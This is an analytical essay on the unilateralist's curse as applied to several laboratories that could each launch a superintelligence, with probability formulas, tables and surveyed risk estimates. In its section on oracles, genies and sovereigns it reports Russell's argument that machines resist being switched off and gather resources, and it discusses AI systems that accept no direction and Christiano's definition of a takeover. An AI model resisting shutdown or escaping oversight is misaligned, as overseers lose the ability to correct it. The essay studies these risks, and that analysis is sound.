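# The unilateralist's curse and the decision to launch a superintelligence

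## The question: several possible launchers and one launch that cannot be undone

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a project to go ahead too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can start it on their own judgement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in the early 2010s, with examples including a spoiled birthday party and the hydrogen bomb. The same reasoning applies if a few AI laboratories or governments one day have to decide whether to launch a machine far more capable than any human and let it act on its own.

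Suppose five laboratories could each launch a superintelligence. Four study the question and hold back. The fifth concludes that the good would outweigh the harm, and launches. The four refusals then make no difference, because the world gets the same machine as if all five had agreed. All five may have been careful and sincere, but none needed the others' consent, and one launch decides the matter for everyone, including the billions of people who could never have launched one themselves.

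### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a study of how to give AI systems the right goals, quotes this definition. A pocket calculator is not a superintelligence, because it outperforms humans only at arithmetic.

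The book's tenth chapter distinguishes several forms that such a system could take, and *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for an online group that read the book together, describes them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world without waiting for commands or approval, in pursuit of objectives that may be broad and very long-range. A sovereign need not be powerful, and the guide points out that an AI that held an office job and never took over anything would also be one. The concern here is with sovereigns that are also superintelligent.

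Governments and chip makers also speak of "sovereign AI", but they mean data centres, and sometimes models, that a country owns and controls. Such a data centre can run a chatbot that does nothing until somebody types a question.

One reason to build a sovereign, even though an oracle sounds much safer, is commercial. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which deals with the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, accepts that a superintelligent oracle is possible in theory, but argues that economic pressure to reduce human oversight pushes strongly towards autonomy. The reading guide adds that a system that has to wait for a person to understand and approve each step may be too slow to compete with one that does not. The boundaries between these types of system are also blurry. A genie told to end poverty and left alone for thirty years would be hard to tell from a sovereign.

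A well-meaning actor who feared human misuse more than technical failure could also prefer a sovereign for unselfish reasons. An oracle or a genie serves whoever controls it, and that person may be a tyrant. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists autonomous AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI meant "to neither require nor accept further direction". It rates this as the hardest kind of friendly AI to build and the one with the least moral hazard, presumably because nobody remains in control who could misuse the AI.

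A launch is an act that starts a sovereign superintelligence running and that nobody can undo. People switch off software all the time, so the claim that a launch is irreversible needs a defence. One reason is the design: if the system accepts no further direction, a builder who got its goals wrong cannot correct them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* recounts another reason, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, since it cannot fulfil the objective when it is off, and a reason to gather money, computing power and knowledge, which help with nearly every objective. People might then have to compete with the machine to switch it off, and a superintelligence would by definition be better at that than they are.

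Russell thinks builders could avoid this by making the machine uncertain about its true objectives, so that it defers to humans and lets them turn it off. More generally, an AI that acts on its own preferences could still prefer to heed human correction. The launch of a "sovereign" AI is therefore not necessarily irreversible. Whether it can be undone depends on the design and on whether the design works. But a laboratory that launches because it trusts its off-switch is relying on one more judgement that may be too optimistic.

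### The winner's curse

The idea behind the unilateralist's curse comes from the economics of auctions. Suppose five companies are bidding for an oil tract under the seabed that is worth $10 million to any of them. Their geologists value it at $6 million, $8 million, $10 million, $12 million and $14 million, so the average is exactly right. Each company bids $1 million less than its own valuation to leave room for a profit. The company with the highest valuation wins at $13 million and loses $3 million. The lowest valuation was just as far off, but the company that overestimates most wins the auction, so the errors don't cancel out as they do in the average.

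Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, first described the winner's curse in 1971. According to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, the company had once bought everything it bid on at a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it told the three to prevent a repeat. *On Competitive Bidding* turned their hypothesis into a formal model and found that it held much more generally than for oil leases. The engineers also saw that the number of rivals matters. They wrote that a company that beats two or three others may feel fine about it, but one that beats fifty should feel "ill."

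Laboratory auctions bear them out. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler 1988) reviews the early experiments. In one, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and similar objects to business students in Boston, who did not know that each jar was worth $8. Over 48 auctions the students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. In another, John Kagel and Dan Levin varied the number of bidders. With three to five bidders, winners made about 65 per cent of the profit that theory predicts for fully rational bidders. With six or seven, they lost 88 cents a round, where theory predicted a gain of $4.68.

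Evidence from real markets is more mixed. One team that Thaler cites examined 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Another team analyzed the same sales using a lower discount rate and different assumptions about oil prices, and found that the companies made money, though 12 of the 18 main bidders would have made more by bidding less. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* recounts how economists argued for years over whether the curse exists outside the laboratory. They disagreed partly because a perfectly rational bidder would foresee the problem and bid low enough to escape it.

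### From bidders to benefactors

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), a working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended the structure to situations where no one is buying anything. The phrase was already in use at the institute, where Stuart Armstrong had put it in the title of a 2012 technical report. The journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg 2016), kept the argument and added more cases.

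A bidder in an auction wants a bargain for herself, whereas each actor in the new setting asks whether a project would be good for everybody and starts it if the answer seems to be yes. The most hopeful judgement again decides the outcome, because it takes only one actor to go ahead. Bostrom and his co-authors call this a unilateralist situation: each member of a group can start a project, or block it, whatever the others think. The new curse is worse than the old one because an oil company that overpays bears its own loss, while a harmful project also hurts people who judged it correctly.

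Letting any one person act alone has an upside, because a good project needs only one person to see its merit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar upside: if one state worked out how to align a superintelligence with human interests and shared the method, other states would probably adopt it.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the curse with invented and historical cases. The invented case closest to launching a superintelligence concerns the climate. Twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the earth by releasing fine particles called sulphate aerosols. Nineteen consider it and decide against it. One judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the global average temperature falls by almost one degree. In both cases, few actors have the means to act and nobody on the planet can opt out of the result.

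The clearest historical failure is Thomas Austin's introduction of rabbits to Australia. The country had virtually no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have brought them in. In 1859 Austin, a wealthy livestock farmer, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The case shows that one person can cause the harm even if everyone else refrains. It is a weaker example of altruism gone wrong, because Austin reportedly also wanted a reminder of home and some hunting.

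Joseph Rotblat's motives fit the theory much better. He was a conscientious man who acted on his estimate of the common good and later thought that estimate wrong. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, noticed that splitting uranium atoms released more neutrons than it took to split them, and realised that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He rightly assumed that physicists elsewhere were finding the same thing. At first he vowed to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others kept quiet for similar reasons. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb, changed his mind and confided in his colleagues. By Bostrom's account, this set off the British atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the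 United States would use the weapon offensively. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether his disclosure did more harm than good.

Nobody has been able to undo the release of the rabbits or the discovery of the chain reaction. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse takes a milder form in reversible projects, where the group wastes resources undoing mistakes, harm may occur before anyone notices it, and actors who disagree may keep reversing each other's actions. After a launch, the more cautious laboratories would have no chance to put things right.

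### Estimates, errors and a common aim

To work out how often such a group goes wrong, let V be the true value of the launch to the common good, which is positive if the launch would make the world better and negative if it would make it worse. Nobody knows V beforehand, so each actor estimates it. An actor's error is the estimate minus V, so it is positive when the actor is too hopeful and negative when the actor is too gloomy. The basic model assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so no actor is inclined toward optimism.

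The standard deviation measures the typical size of the errors. Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about two-thirds of errors lie within one standard deviation of zero and about 95% lie within two. They set the standard deviation to 1, so V is also measured in standard deviations. A launch with V = −1 would do harm about as large as the typical error in judging it.

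Errors are independent when knowing one actor's error does not help predict another's. Two laboratories that study the dangers separately, using different evidence, come fairly close to this. If both rely on the same faulty safety test, part of their error is shared, and they will tend to be too optimistic at the same time. The basic model assumes full independence, which is a strong assumption for organisations that read the same papers and hire from the same universities.

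Suppose that V = −1, so the launch would be harmful, and that five laboratories estimate V at −2.1, −1.6, −0.9, −0.7 and +0.3. The average of these estimates is exactly −1. But each laboratory follows the naive rule, which is to launch if and only if its own estimate is above zero, so the fifth launches. Its error was +1.3. Only about one laboratory in ten would err upwards by that much or more, but the chance that at least one does so rises with every laboratory that joins the group.

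Most of what is distinctive about the theory depends on the assumption that every actor wants the common good and that V is the same whoever launches. The actors disagree only about how much good the launch would do. Bostrom and colleagues leave the common good fairly open. It includes the wellbeing of all persons and other morally significant individuals, and may also include how wellbeing is distributed and things that have value in themselves.

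Real laboratories and states may also act from self-interest, since they have investors or enemies to consider. A note in the working paper adds two other ways a self-interested actor can go wrong: what benefits the actor may harm everyone else, and the actor may overestimate even the benefit to itself. Work on AI races usually starts with self-interested motives. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), for example, traces the race to the belief that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Bostrom's curse can arise without rivals or the fear of them, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the curse's name for an effect between competitors. In that effect, the actors who most fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry, because they trust their rivals' safety precautions less than their own.

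The assumption that every potential launcher is altruistic is unrealistic, but the theory does not need it to be realistic. Setting aside greed and rivalry shows whether launches would still happen too often without them. If they would, putting a conscientious person in charge of every laboratory would not be enough to prevent the excess.

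## How independent judgement leads to too many launches

Among well-meaning actors, the chance that a harmful launch goes ahead depends on how harmful it is, how much their estimates of its value vary and how many of them could launch. Bostrom and colleagues combine these three factors in a one-line formula, which is easiest to follow by starting with one laboratory and then adding others.

### From one laboratory to several

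A laboratory's estimate of a launch's value is the true value, V, plus the laboratory's own error, d. Under the naive rule, it therefore approves a harmful launch only if it overestimates the value by more than the size of the harm. If V = −1, for example, d must be above +1.

How likely that is depends on how the errors spread, which mathematicians describe with a cumulative distribution function, F. For any number x, F(x) is the chance that an error comes out at x or lower. F(−V) is therefore the chance that the error is too small to mislead the laboratory, and the rest is the chance p that it wrongly approves the launch:

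p = 1 − F(−V)

For the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, F(1) is about 0.84, so a single laboratory would approve a launch with V = −1 about 16 per cent of the time.

Now let N laboratories judge the same launch. The world escapes only if all of them hold back. Because their errors are independent, the chance of that is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case somebody launches, so the chance P of a harmful launch is:

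P = 1 − F(−V)^N

With five laboratories, the chance that all of them reject the harmful launch is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 0.42, so P is 58 per cent. Each laboratory is right about five times out of six, but the launch still happens more often than not. In about seven in ten of those launches, only one laboratory approved.

The table applies the formula to bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1.

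| Possible launchers | V = −0.5 | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77% | 49.9% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability of a launch at V = −1 passes 50 per cent with four actors. Their formula gives just under 50 per cent for four actors, so it takes five to pass that mark. The error doesn't affect their argument, which depends on how fast the probability rises with the number of actors.

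At V = −2, the risk almost doubles each time the number of actors doubles. Mistakes that large are rare, so two actors seldom both make one, and each additional actor adds nearly its full p to the risk. At V = −0.5, the risk starts high, and adding actors beyond ten barely increases it.

On these assumptions, the expected loss is greatest for launches that are bad but not obviously bad. The worst launches are the least likely to go ahead, because hardly anyone mistakes them for good ones. With five actors, the expected loss (the harm multiplied by its probability) is 0.58 at V = −1, but only 0.22 at V = −2 and 0.02 at V = −3. It peaks close to V = −1, where the harm is about as large as the typical error. With twenty actors, the peak moves to about V = −1.4.

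How obviously bad a launch is depends on how good the judges are, since the model measures V in standard deviations of their errors. If their errors were typically twice as large, the same launch would count as −1 instead of −2. The chance that at least one of five actors would start it would then rise from 11 to 58 per cent. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, expects this to matter most for rare disasters, because there is little data on them and forecasts rely heavily on models. Different actors then reach very different views and, in his words, "the curse bites harder."

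### How far the highest estimate overshoots

Whether anyone launches depends only on the highest of the N estimates, so a second measure of the problem is how far that estimate exceeds the true value on average.

Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the exact formula for the general case. For the highest of N bell-curve errors it reduces to:

average overshoot = N × ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

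Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is its cumulative distribution function, the F of the previous formulas. The integral runs over every error x that the most hopeful actor might make. For each one, φ(x) measures how likely a given actor is to make that error, and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the chance that the other N − 1 actors all have lower errors. The factor N is there because any of the N actors could be the most hopeful.

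With two actors, the highest estimate overshoots by an average of 0.56 standard deviations. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.16 for five actors, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The overshoot grows slowly after that. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, an economics textbook chapter, gives 2.51 for a hundred bidders in an auction and 4.86 for a million. Adding a few actors therefore raises the highest estimate much more when the group is small than when it is large.

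The error of +1.3 that led to a launch in the earlier example was not especially bad luck. If a launch is worth −1, the highest of five laboratories' estimates averages +0.16, which is above zero. With ten laboratories, it averages +0.54.

If the same laboratories averaged their estimates, adding more laboratories would make the result more accurate, because their errors would tend to cancel. The average of five estimates typically misses the truth by 0.45 standard deviations, and the average of twenty by 0.22. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, relies on the same effect. But under the naive rule, the launch depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise further above the truth as laboratories are added.

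Bostrom and colleagues therefore distinguish a bias in the group from a bias in its members. Each member errs upwards as often as downwards, so an inspector who reviewed any laboratory's past forecasts would find no tendency to optimism. But the group launches as though its members were far too optimistic. The oil engineers who first described the winner's curse saw the same pattern within a single company. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes them as saying that a company's estimates may be right on average over all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins.

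Five unbiased laboratories are less likely than one optimistic laboratory to launch something very harmful, but about as likely to launch something moderately harmful. Suppose the optimist's estimates run 1.16 too high on average, which is the average overshoot of the highest of five unbiased estimates. At V = −1, at least one of the five launches 58 per cent of the time, and the optimist launches 56 per cent of the time. At V = −2, the figures are 11 and 20 per cent. The difference arises because the highest of five estimates varies less than a single estimate. Its standard deviation is about 0.67, by the approximation formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, against 1 for a single estimate.

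A single decision-maker can overshoot too. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who ranks options by unbiased estimates and picks the top one should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. Suppose a laboratory compares ten candidate designs for a sovereign, each with a true value of −1. If its ten errors are independent, it has an 82 per cent chance of finding at least one design that looks good, the same chance as if ten laboratories independently judged the same design. In practice the same staff and tests would produce all ten estimates, so the errors would be correlated and the chance would be lower.

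### Why the group rarely misses a good launch

If V is positive, holding back is a mistake. The launch is missed only if all N laboratories underestimate its value by at least V, which happens with probability F(−V)^N. A single laboratory would miss a launch worth +1 about 16 per cent of the time, while five laboratories would all miss it about 0.01 per cent of the time.

Even a launch that is only just worthwhile is very likely to go ahead. If V is slightly above zero, each laboratory is about as likely to approve as not, and the chance that all five refuse is one half to the fifth power, or 3 per cent. With ten laboratories, it is 0.1 per cent. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* gives the corresponding result for auctions, where the highest of five unbiased estimates is too high 97 per cent of the time.

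To weigh this benefit against the extra harmful launches, suppose that half of all possible launches are worth +1 and half are worth −1. Bostrom and colleagues give the expected payoff of a launch under the naive rule as V(1 − F(−V)^N), which is its value times the chance that someone starts it. An actor who always knew a launch's true value would start every good launch and no bad one, earning 0.50 on average.

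| Possible launchers | Good launches that go ahead | Harmful launches that go ahead | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 97% | 29% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 58% | 0.21 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 82% | 0.09 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 97% | 0.02 |

Adding a second laboratory makes no difference on balance, because it adds exactly as many good launches as harmful ones. This holds for any symmetrical spread of errors and values. Losses begin with the third laboratory, because the group already makes nearly all the good launches and extra laboratories mostly add bad ones. With twenty laboratories, the group launches almost everything, and its payoff is close to the zero it would get by always launching.

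Even a second laboratory makes things worse if most possible launches are harmful, but a few extra laboratories may be an improvement if most are good. Armstrong points out that a market economy depends on this effect. It encourages innovators to pursue projects that most people think worthless, and that usually are, because the occasional success pays for the failures. But the losses from a failed start-up fall mostly on its backers, and everyone else is free to try again.

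Bostrom and colleagues note that if unilateralist situations repeat, too many projects go ahead. But a superintelligence launch may not be one of a long series over which results can be averaged. If there is a single, irreversible launch, the useful figure is the chance that it goes wrong, and a good record on other decisions would not make up for a failure.

### Large numbers and very large errors

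The working paper proves that if F(−V) is below 1, the chance P that somebody wrongly launches rises steadily towards 1 as the number of possible launchers, N, grows. This holds however bad the project is. P is 1 − F(−V)^N, and F(−V)^N gets as close to zero as one likes when N is large enough, so P approaches 1.

The number of actors needed for a near-certain launch rises steeply with the harm. If errors follow a bell curve, P reaches 99 per cent with 27 actors when V = −1, about 200 when V = −2 and about 3,400 when V = −3. Hundreds or thousands of actors are plausible when a technology is cheap. Armstrong's example is cooling the climate with sulphate particles, which he thinks most cities could afford. With that many possible actors, he writes, it becomes "almost certain" that someone will start. He does not expect a real city to do it, because countries now settle such matters through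 long negotiations.

Thousands of organisations are unlikely to be able to launch a superintelligence in the near future, so the rise in the probability of a launch over the first five or ten actors matters more than its limit as the number of actors grows.

The theorem has one exception, when F(−V) equals 1, meaning that errors have an upper limit and the harm is greater than that limit. If no laboratory could ever overestimate a launch by more than 1.5, a launch with V = −2 would look bad to all of them and would never happen, however many laboratories there were. The limit would not prevent less harmful launches. If errors were spread evenly between −1.5 and +1.5, each laboratory would have a one in six chance of approving a launch with V = −1. With twenty laboratories, the chance of a launch would be 97 per cent, the same as with the bell curve.

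Judgements about a superintelligence do not seem to have such a limit. A builder may expect the machine to follow its instructions and cure every disease when launching it would cause human extinction. Some errors may be so large that no serious laboratory would make them, but the exception applies only if even the least careful potential launcher could not make them.

The low figures for V = −3 depend on the bell curve making very large errors extremely rare. Distributions with the same standard deviation but fatter tails produce more very large errors, and also more errors close to zero. If errors followed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, twenty actors would start a launch with V = −3 about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent under the bell curve. Five actors would start one with V = −1 less often, 38 per cent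 of the time compared with 58.

The table's figures for the most harmful launches are therefore its least reliable, and they are probably the ones that matter most for a machine that nobody can switch off. There is no record of past launches to test the curves against.

### Optimism and pessimism

So far each actor has been as likely to overestimate the launch's value as to underestimate it, but real actors may lean one way. If every estimate is too high by an amount b, the chance that one actor wrongly approves becomes 1 − F(−V − b), the same as if the launch were better by b than it is. The first table still applies if it is read one or more columns to the left.

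When V = −1, as before, one unbiased laboratory launches 16 per cent of the time, and one with an optimism of 0.5 launches 31 per cent of the time. With five laboratories, at least one launches 58 per cent of the time if they are unbiased and 84 per cent of the time if they all have that optimism. In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues distinguish optimism bias from the curse. A strong enough bias could lead a lone actor to start a very harmful project, but that would not be an instance of the curse, which comes from the number of actors.

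Better forecasting methods might remove the optimism and bring the chance that at least one of five laboratories launches from 84 per cent back to 58. Removing bias could not lower it further to 16 per cent, because the laboratories are already unbiased at 58. For that, the forecasting methods would have to make the errors smaller, or the group would have to change how it decides.

There is some reason to expect the builders of a superintelligence to be optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people cannot start a project only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means. Those who kept going are then more optimistic on average than the original group, even if everyone's judgement was unbiased at first.

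Pessimism makes a launch less likely. If every laboratory underestimates the value of a launch by 1 on average, a launch with V = −1 looks on average like −2, and at least one of five laboratories launches 11 per cent of the time. Enough pessimism can cancel the group's bias, in the sense that a launch with V = 0 goes ahead half the time, as it would with one unbiased judge. This takes a pessimism of about 1.13 standard deviations for five laboratories and about 1.82 for twenty.

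But pessimism does not adjust to the number of rivals. Laboratories with the right amount of pessimism for a group of five would be too reckless in a group of twenty, and one of them acting alone would reject more than half of the launches worth +1. As long as errors can still lead some actor to approve the launch, P keeps rising with N. With a pessimism of 1 and V = −1, P is 37 per cent for twenty laboratories and 90 per cent for a hundred. Bostrom and colleagues accept that pessimism may sometimes balance the curse, but suspect that this is rare.

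The coin-jar auctions that Thaler describes suggest how pessimistic a group can be on average and still have a member who bids too much. The students' guesses were more than a third too low on average, and Thaler notes that their dislike of risk should have lowered the bids further, yet the winners still overpaid.

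## Who could launch a superintelligence, and how far their estimates differ

In the formula, the chance of a harmful launch depends on how many actors could launch and how widely their estimates vary. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the count has to start from the organisations that seem closest to building one. The spread has to be estimated from what researchers and company leaders say about the risk.

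### How many actors there are

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed 241 of the general-purpose language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that were on one commercial platform in early November 2026. The models came from 33 developers, which is a generous upper limit on how many could launch a superintelligence, since most of the 33 are far behind the leading developers.

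The leading group is much smaller. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present*, compares the situation to "ten separate Manhattan projects" run by competing corporations. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a future in which one to five companies control the most capable AIs. In late 2026 the best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China has several more. Five to ten is therefore a fair range for N.

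It also matters who decides inside a company. If the chief executive can launch alone, the company counts as one actor with that person's errors. If the board must also agree, a mistaken launch requires both to be wrong. OpenAI has a company-wide safety and security committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked there, sits on it and on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But directors who know only what management tells them will tend to repeat its mistakes, so their approval is not an independent check. And if several teams could each start the system without approval, the company contains several potential launchers.

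Governments could raise or lower the number of potential launchers. The United States or China might build a system of its own, or might forbid companies to launch without permission, which would leave one potential launcher instead of many. Forecasters disagree about how soon governments will step in. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, those who expected early restrictions cited Anthropic's voluntary withholding of its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected late ones argued that voluntary restraint by the industry substitutes for state action. Without rules, the number of potential launchers stays high, and Armstrong argued in 2016 that the curse matters most where society has no protective measures, giving future AI as an example.

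The number of actors able to launch a superintelligence could also jump suddenly. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Some developers publish their weights, and thieves might copy the rest. Christiano, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there would be "a good chance" of a leak or a theft. Mowshowitz's summary adds that a company has some chance of protecting a model it keeps to itself, but probably none of protecting one that runs on rented cloud computers around the world if a state wants it.

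A laboratory that builds a system and decides against launching it may therefore end up supplying it to someone who will. If theft or publication raised the number of potential launchers from five to twenty, the chance of a launch when V = −1 would rise from 58 to 97 per cent. The newcomers would probably not be the most careful of the twenty.

### What researchers estimate

The largest surveys of researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has run them since 2016. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, reports the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was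 18 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

A year earlier, the median had been 5 per cent in a survey of 2,778 researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Kauk reanalysed the data and found that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the general question ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

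The researchers who answered the survey are not the people who would decide on a launch. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, and only about 10 per cent replied. According to the survey report, staff at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents expected a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they expected the chance that every occupation could be automated to reach 50 per cent only by 2098.

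Other surveys ask about lesser disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years above 10 per cent if nothing changed. With practical countermeasures, five remained above 10 per cent. These figures can't stand in for the risk of launching a superintelligence, because "catastrophic" included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which an ordinary recession can exceed.

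### What laboratory leaders and critics say

Many of the public estimates by named people date from September 2026. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on giving AI systems the right goals, publicly agreed with him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

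The table lists the estimates that he and others have given. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes those of Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) includes one from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. Christiano gave his in the podcast that Mowshowitz discusses and in a lecture in Toronto, which MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) dates to 9 November. The figures for two company heads, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, are second-hand. Amodei's comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and Musk's from Garton Ash's column.

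| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | Human extinction, with no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
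| Paul Christiano | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover, if developers build as fast and as easily as they can |
| Paul Christiano | closer to 10% than to 1% | Loss of control within the next year |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 10–20% | AI killing everyone |

Christiano's lecture is the fullest of these statements. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals run things on Earth as humans do now, and people are as helpless to stop them as one person would be to stop the American military. He sees a high risk of this within three years and some risk within the next six to twelve months. But he said that no quantitative model supports any such number, and that there is no class of similar events from which to calculate one. If someone else said 10 or 90 per cent,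 he would have no calculation to prove them wrong.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of AI risk from under 0.01 per cent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus fears that AI will make cyberattacks and biological weapons worse, but sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity soon, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody can test the predictions. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, adds that making a deadly virus takes far more than a design, and that most attempts would probably fail. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,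 told the same outlet that extinction is the most likely outcome.

Some of this variation comes from people answering different questions. Christiano's figures range from about 10 to 50 per cent because one covers the next year and the other assumes that developers take no care. Hinton accepts 10 per cent for the next decade but has also given 50 per cent for extinction in general, because, as Garton Ash quotes him, he hasn't "got a clue how to estimate the real number". But even when the survey asked everyone the same question, answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

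These numbers mostly describe the total risk from everybody's AI, and none is quite what a laboratory needs to decide on a launch. The laboratory has to judge its own system and compare launching it with leaving it switched off. Someone could put the total risk at 50 per cent and still think one particular design was safe.

### Disagreeing about the facts and about acceptable risk

Two people can agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to launch. Suppose that a successful launch would be worth B to the common good and a catastrophe would cost L. If the risk of catastrophe is r, the launch is worth making on average when

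(1 − r) × B > r × L

or, rearranged, when r is below B / (B + L). Somebody who accepts a risk of up to 10 per cent therefore thinks that a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as a success would be good. Somebody who accepts 33 per cent thinks that it would be only twice as bad. Evidence about the machine bears on r. B and L depend partly on moral views, for example on how much the people who would never be born after an extinction count.

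Surveys show signs of both disagreements. Among the researchers in the 2023 survey who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Many apparent optimists therefore think the balance is favourable despite a real chance of disaster.

A small survey from October 2026 suggests the same. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers about AI that can improve itself. About 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and almost 40 per cent wanted companies to slow down work on the most advanced systems. So at least a fifth of the researchers found a major risk plausible but did not want a slowdown.

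Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, according to International Business Times. If so, they were mistaken about the facts. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first", which reflects how much risk they will accept or what they expect rivals to do. Coxon left in protest, and his former colleagues might describe themselves differently.

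Leaders' own estimates are puzzling in the same way. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so neither would launch if he applied a limit of 10 per cent to his own estimate. They may accept a higher risk, expect the risk to fall before anyone launches, or think that somebody else would launch anyway. Amodei and more than a thousand other insiders have also signed an open letter calling for a deliberate slowdown. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, gave a limit rather than an estimate, telling Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that it is "not acceptable" to deploy models that could evade human control.

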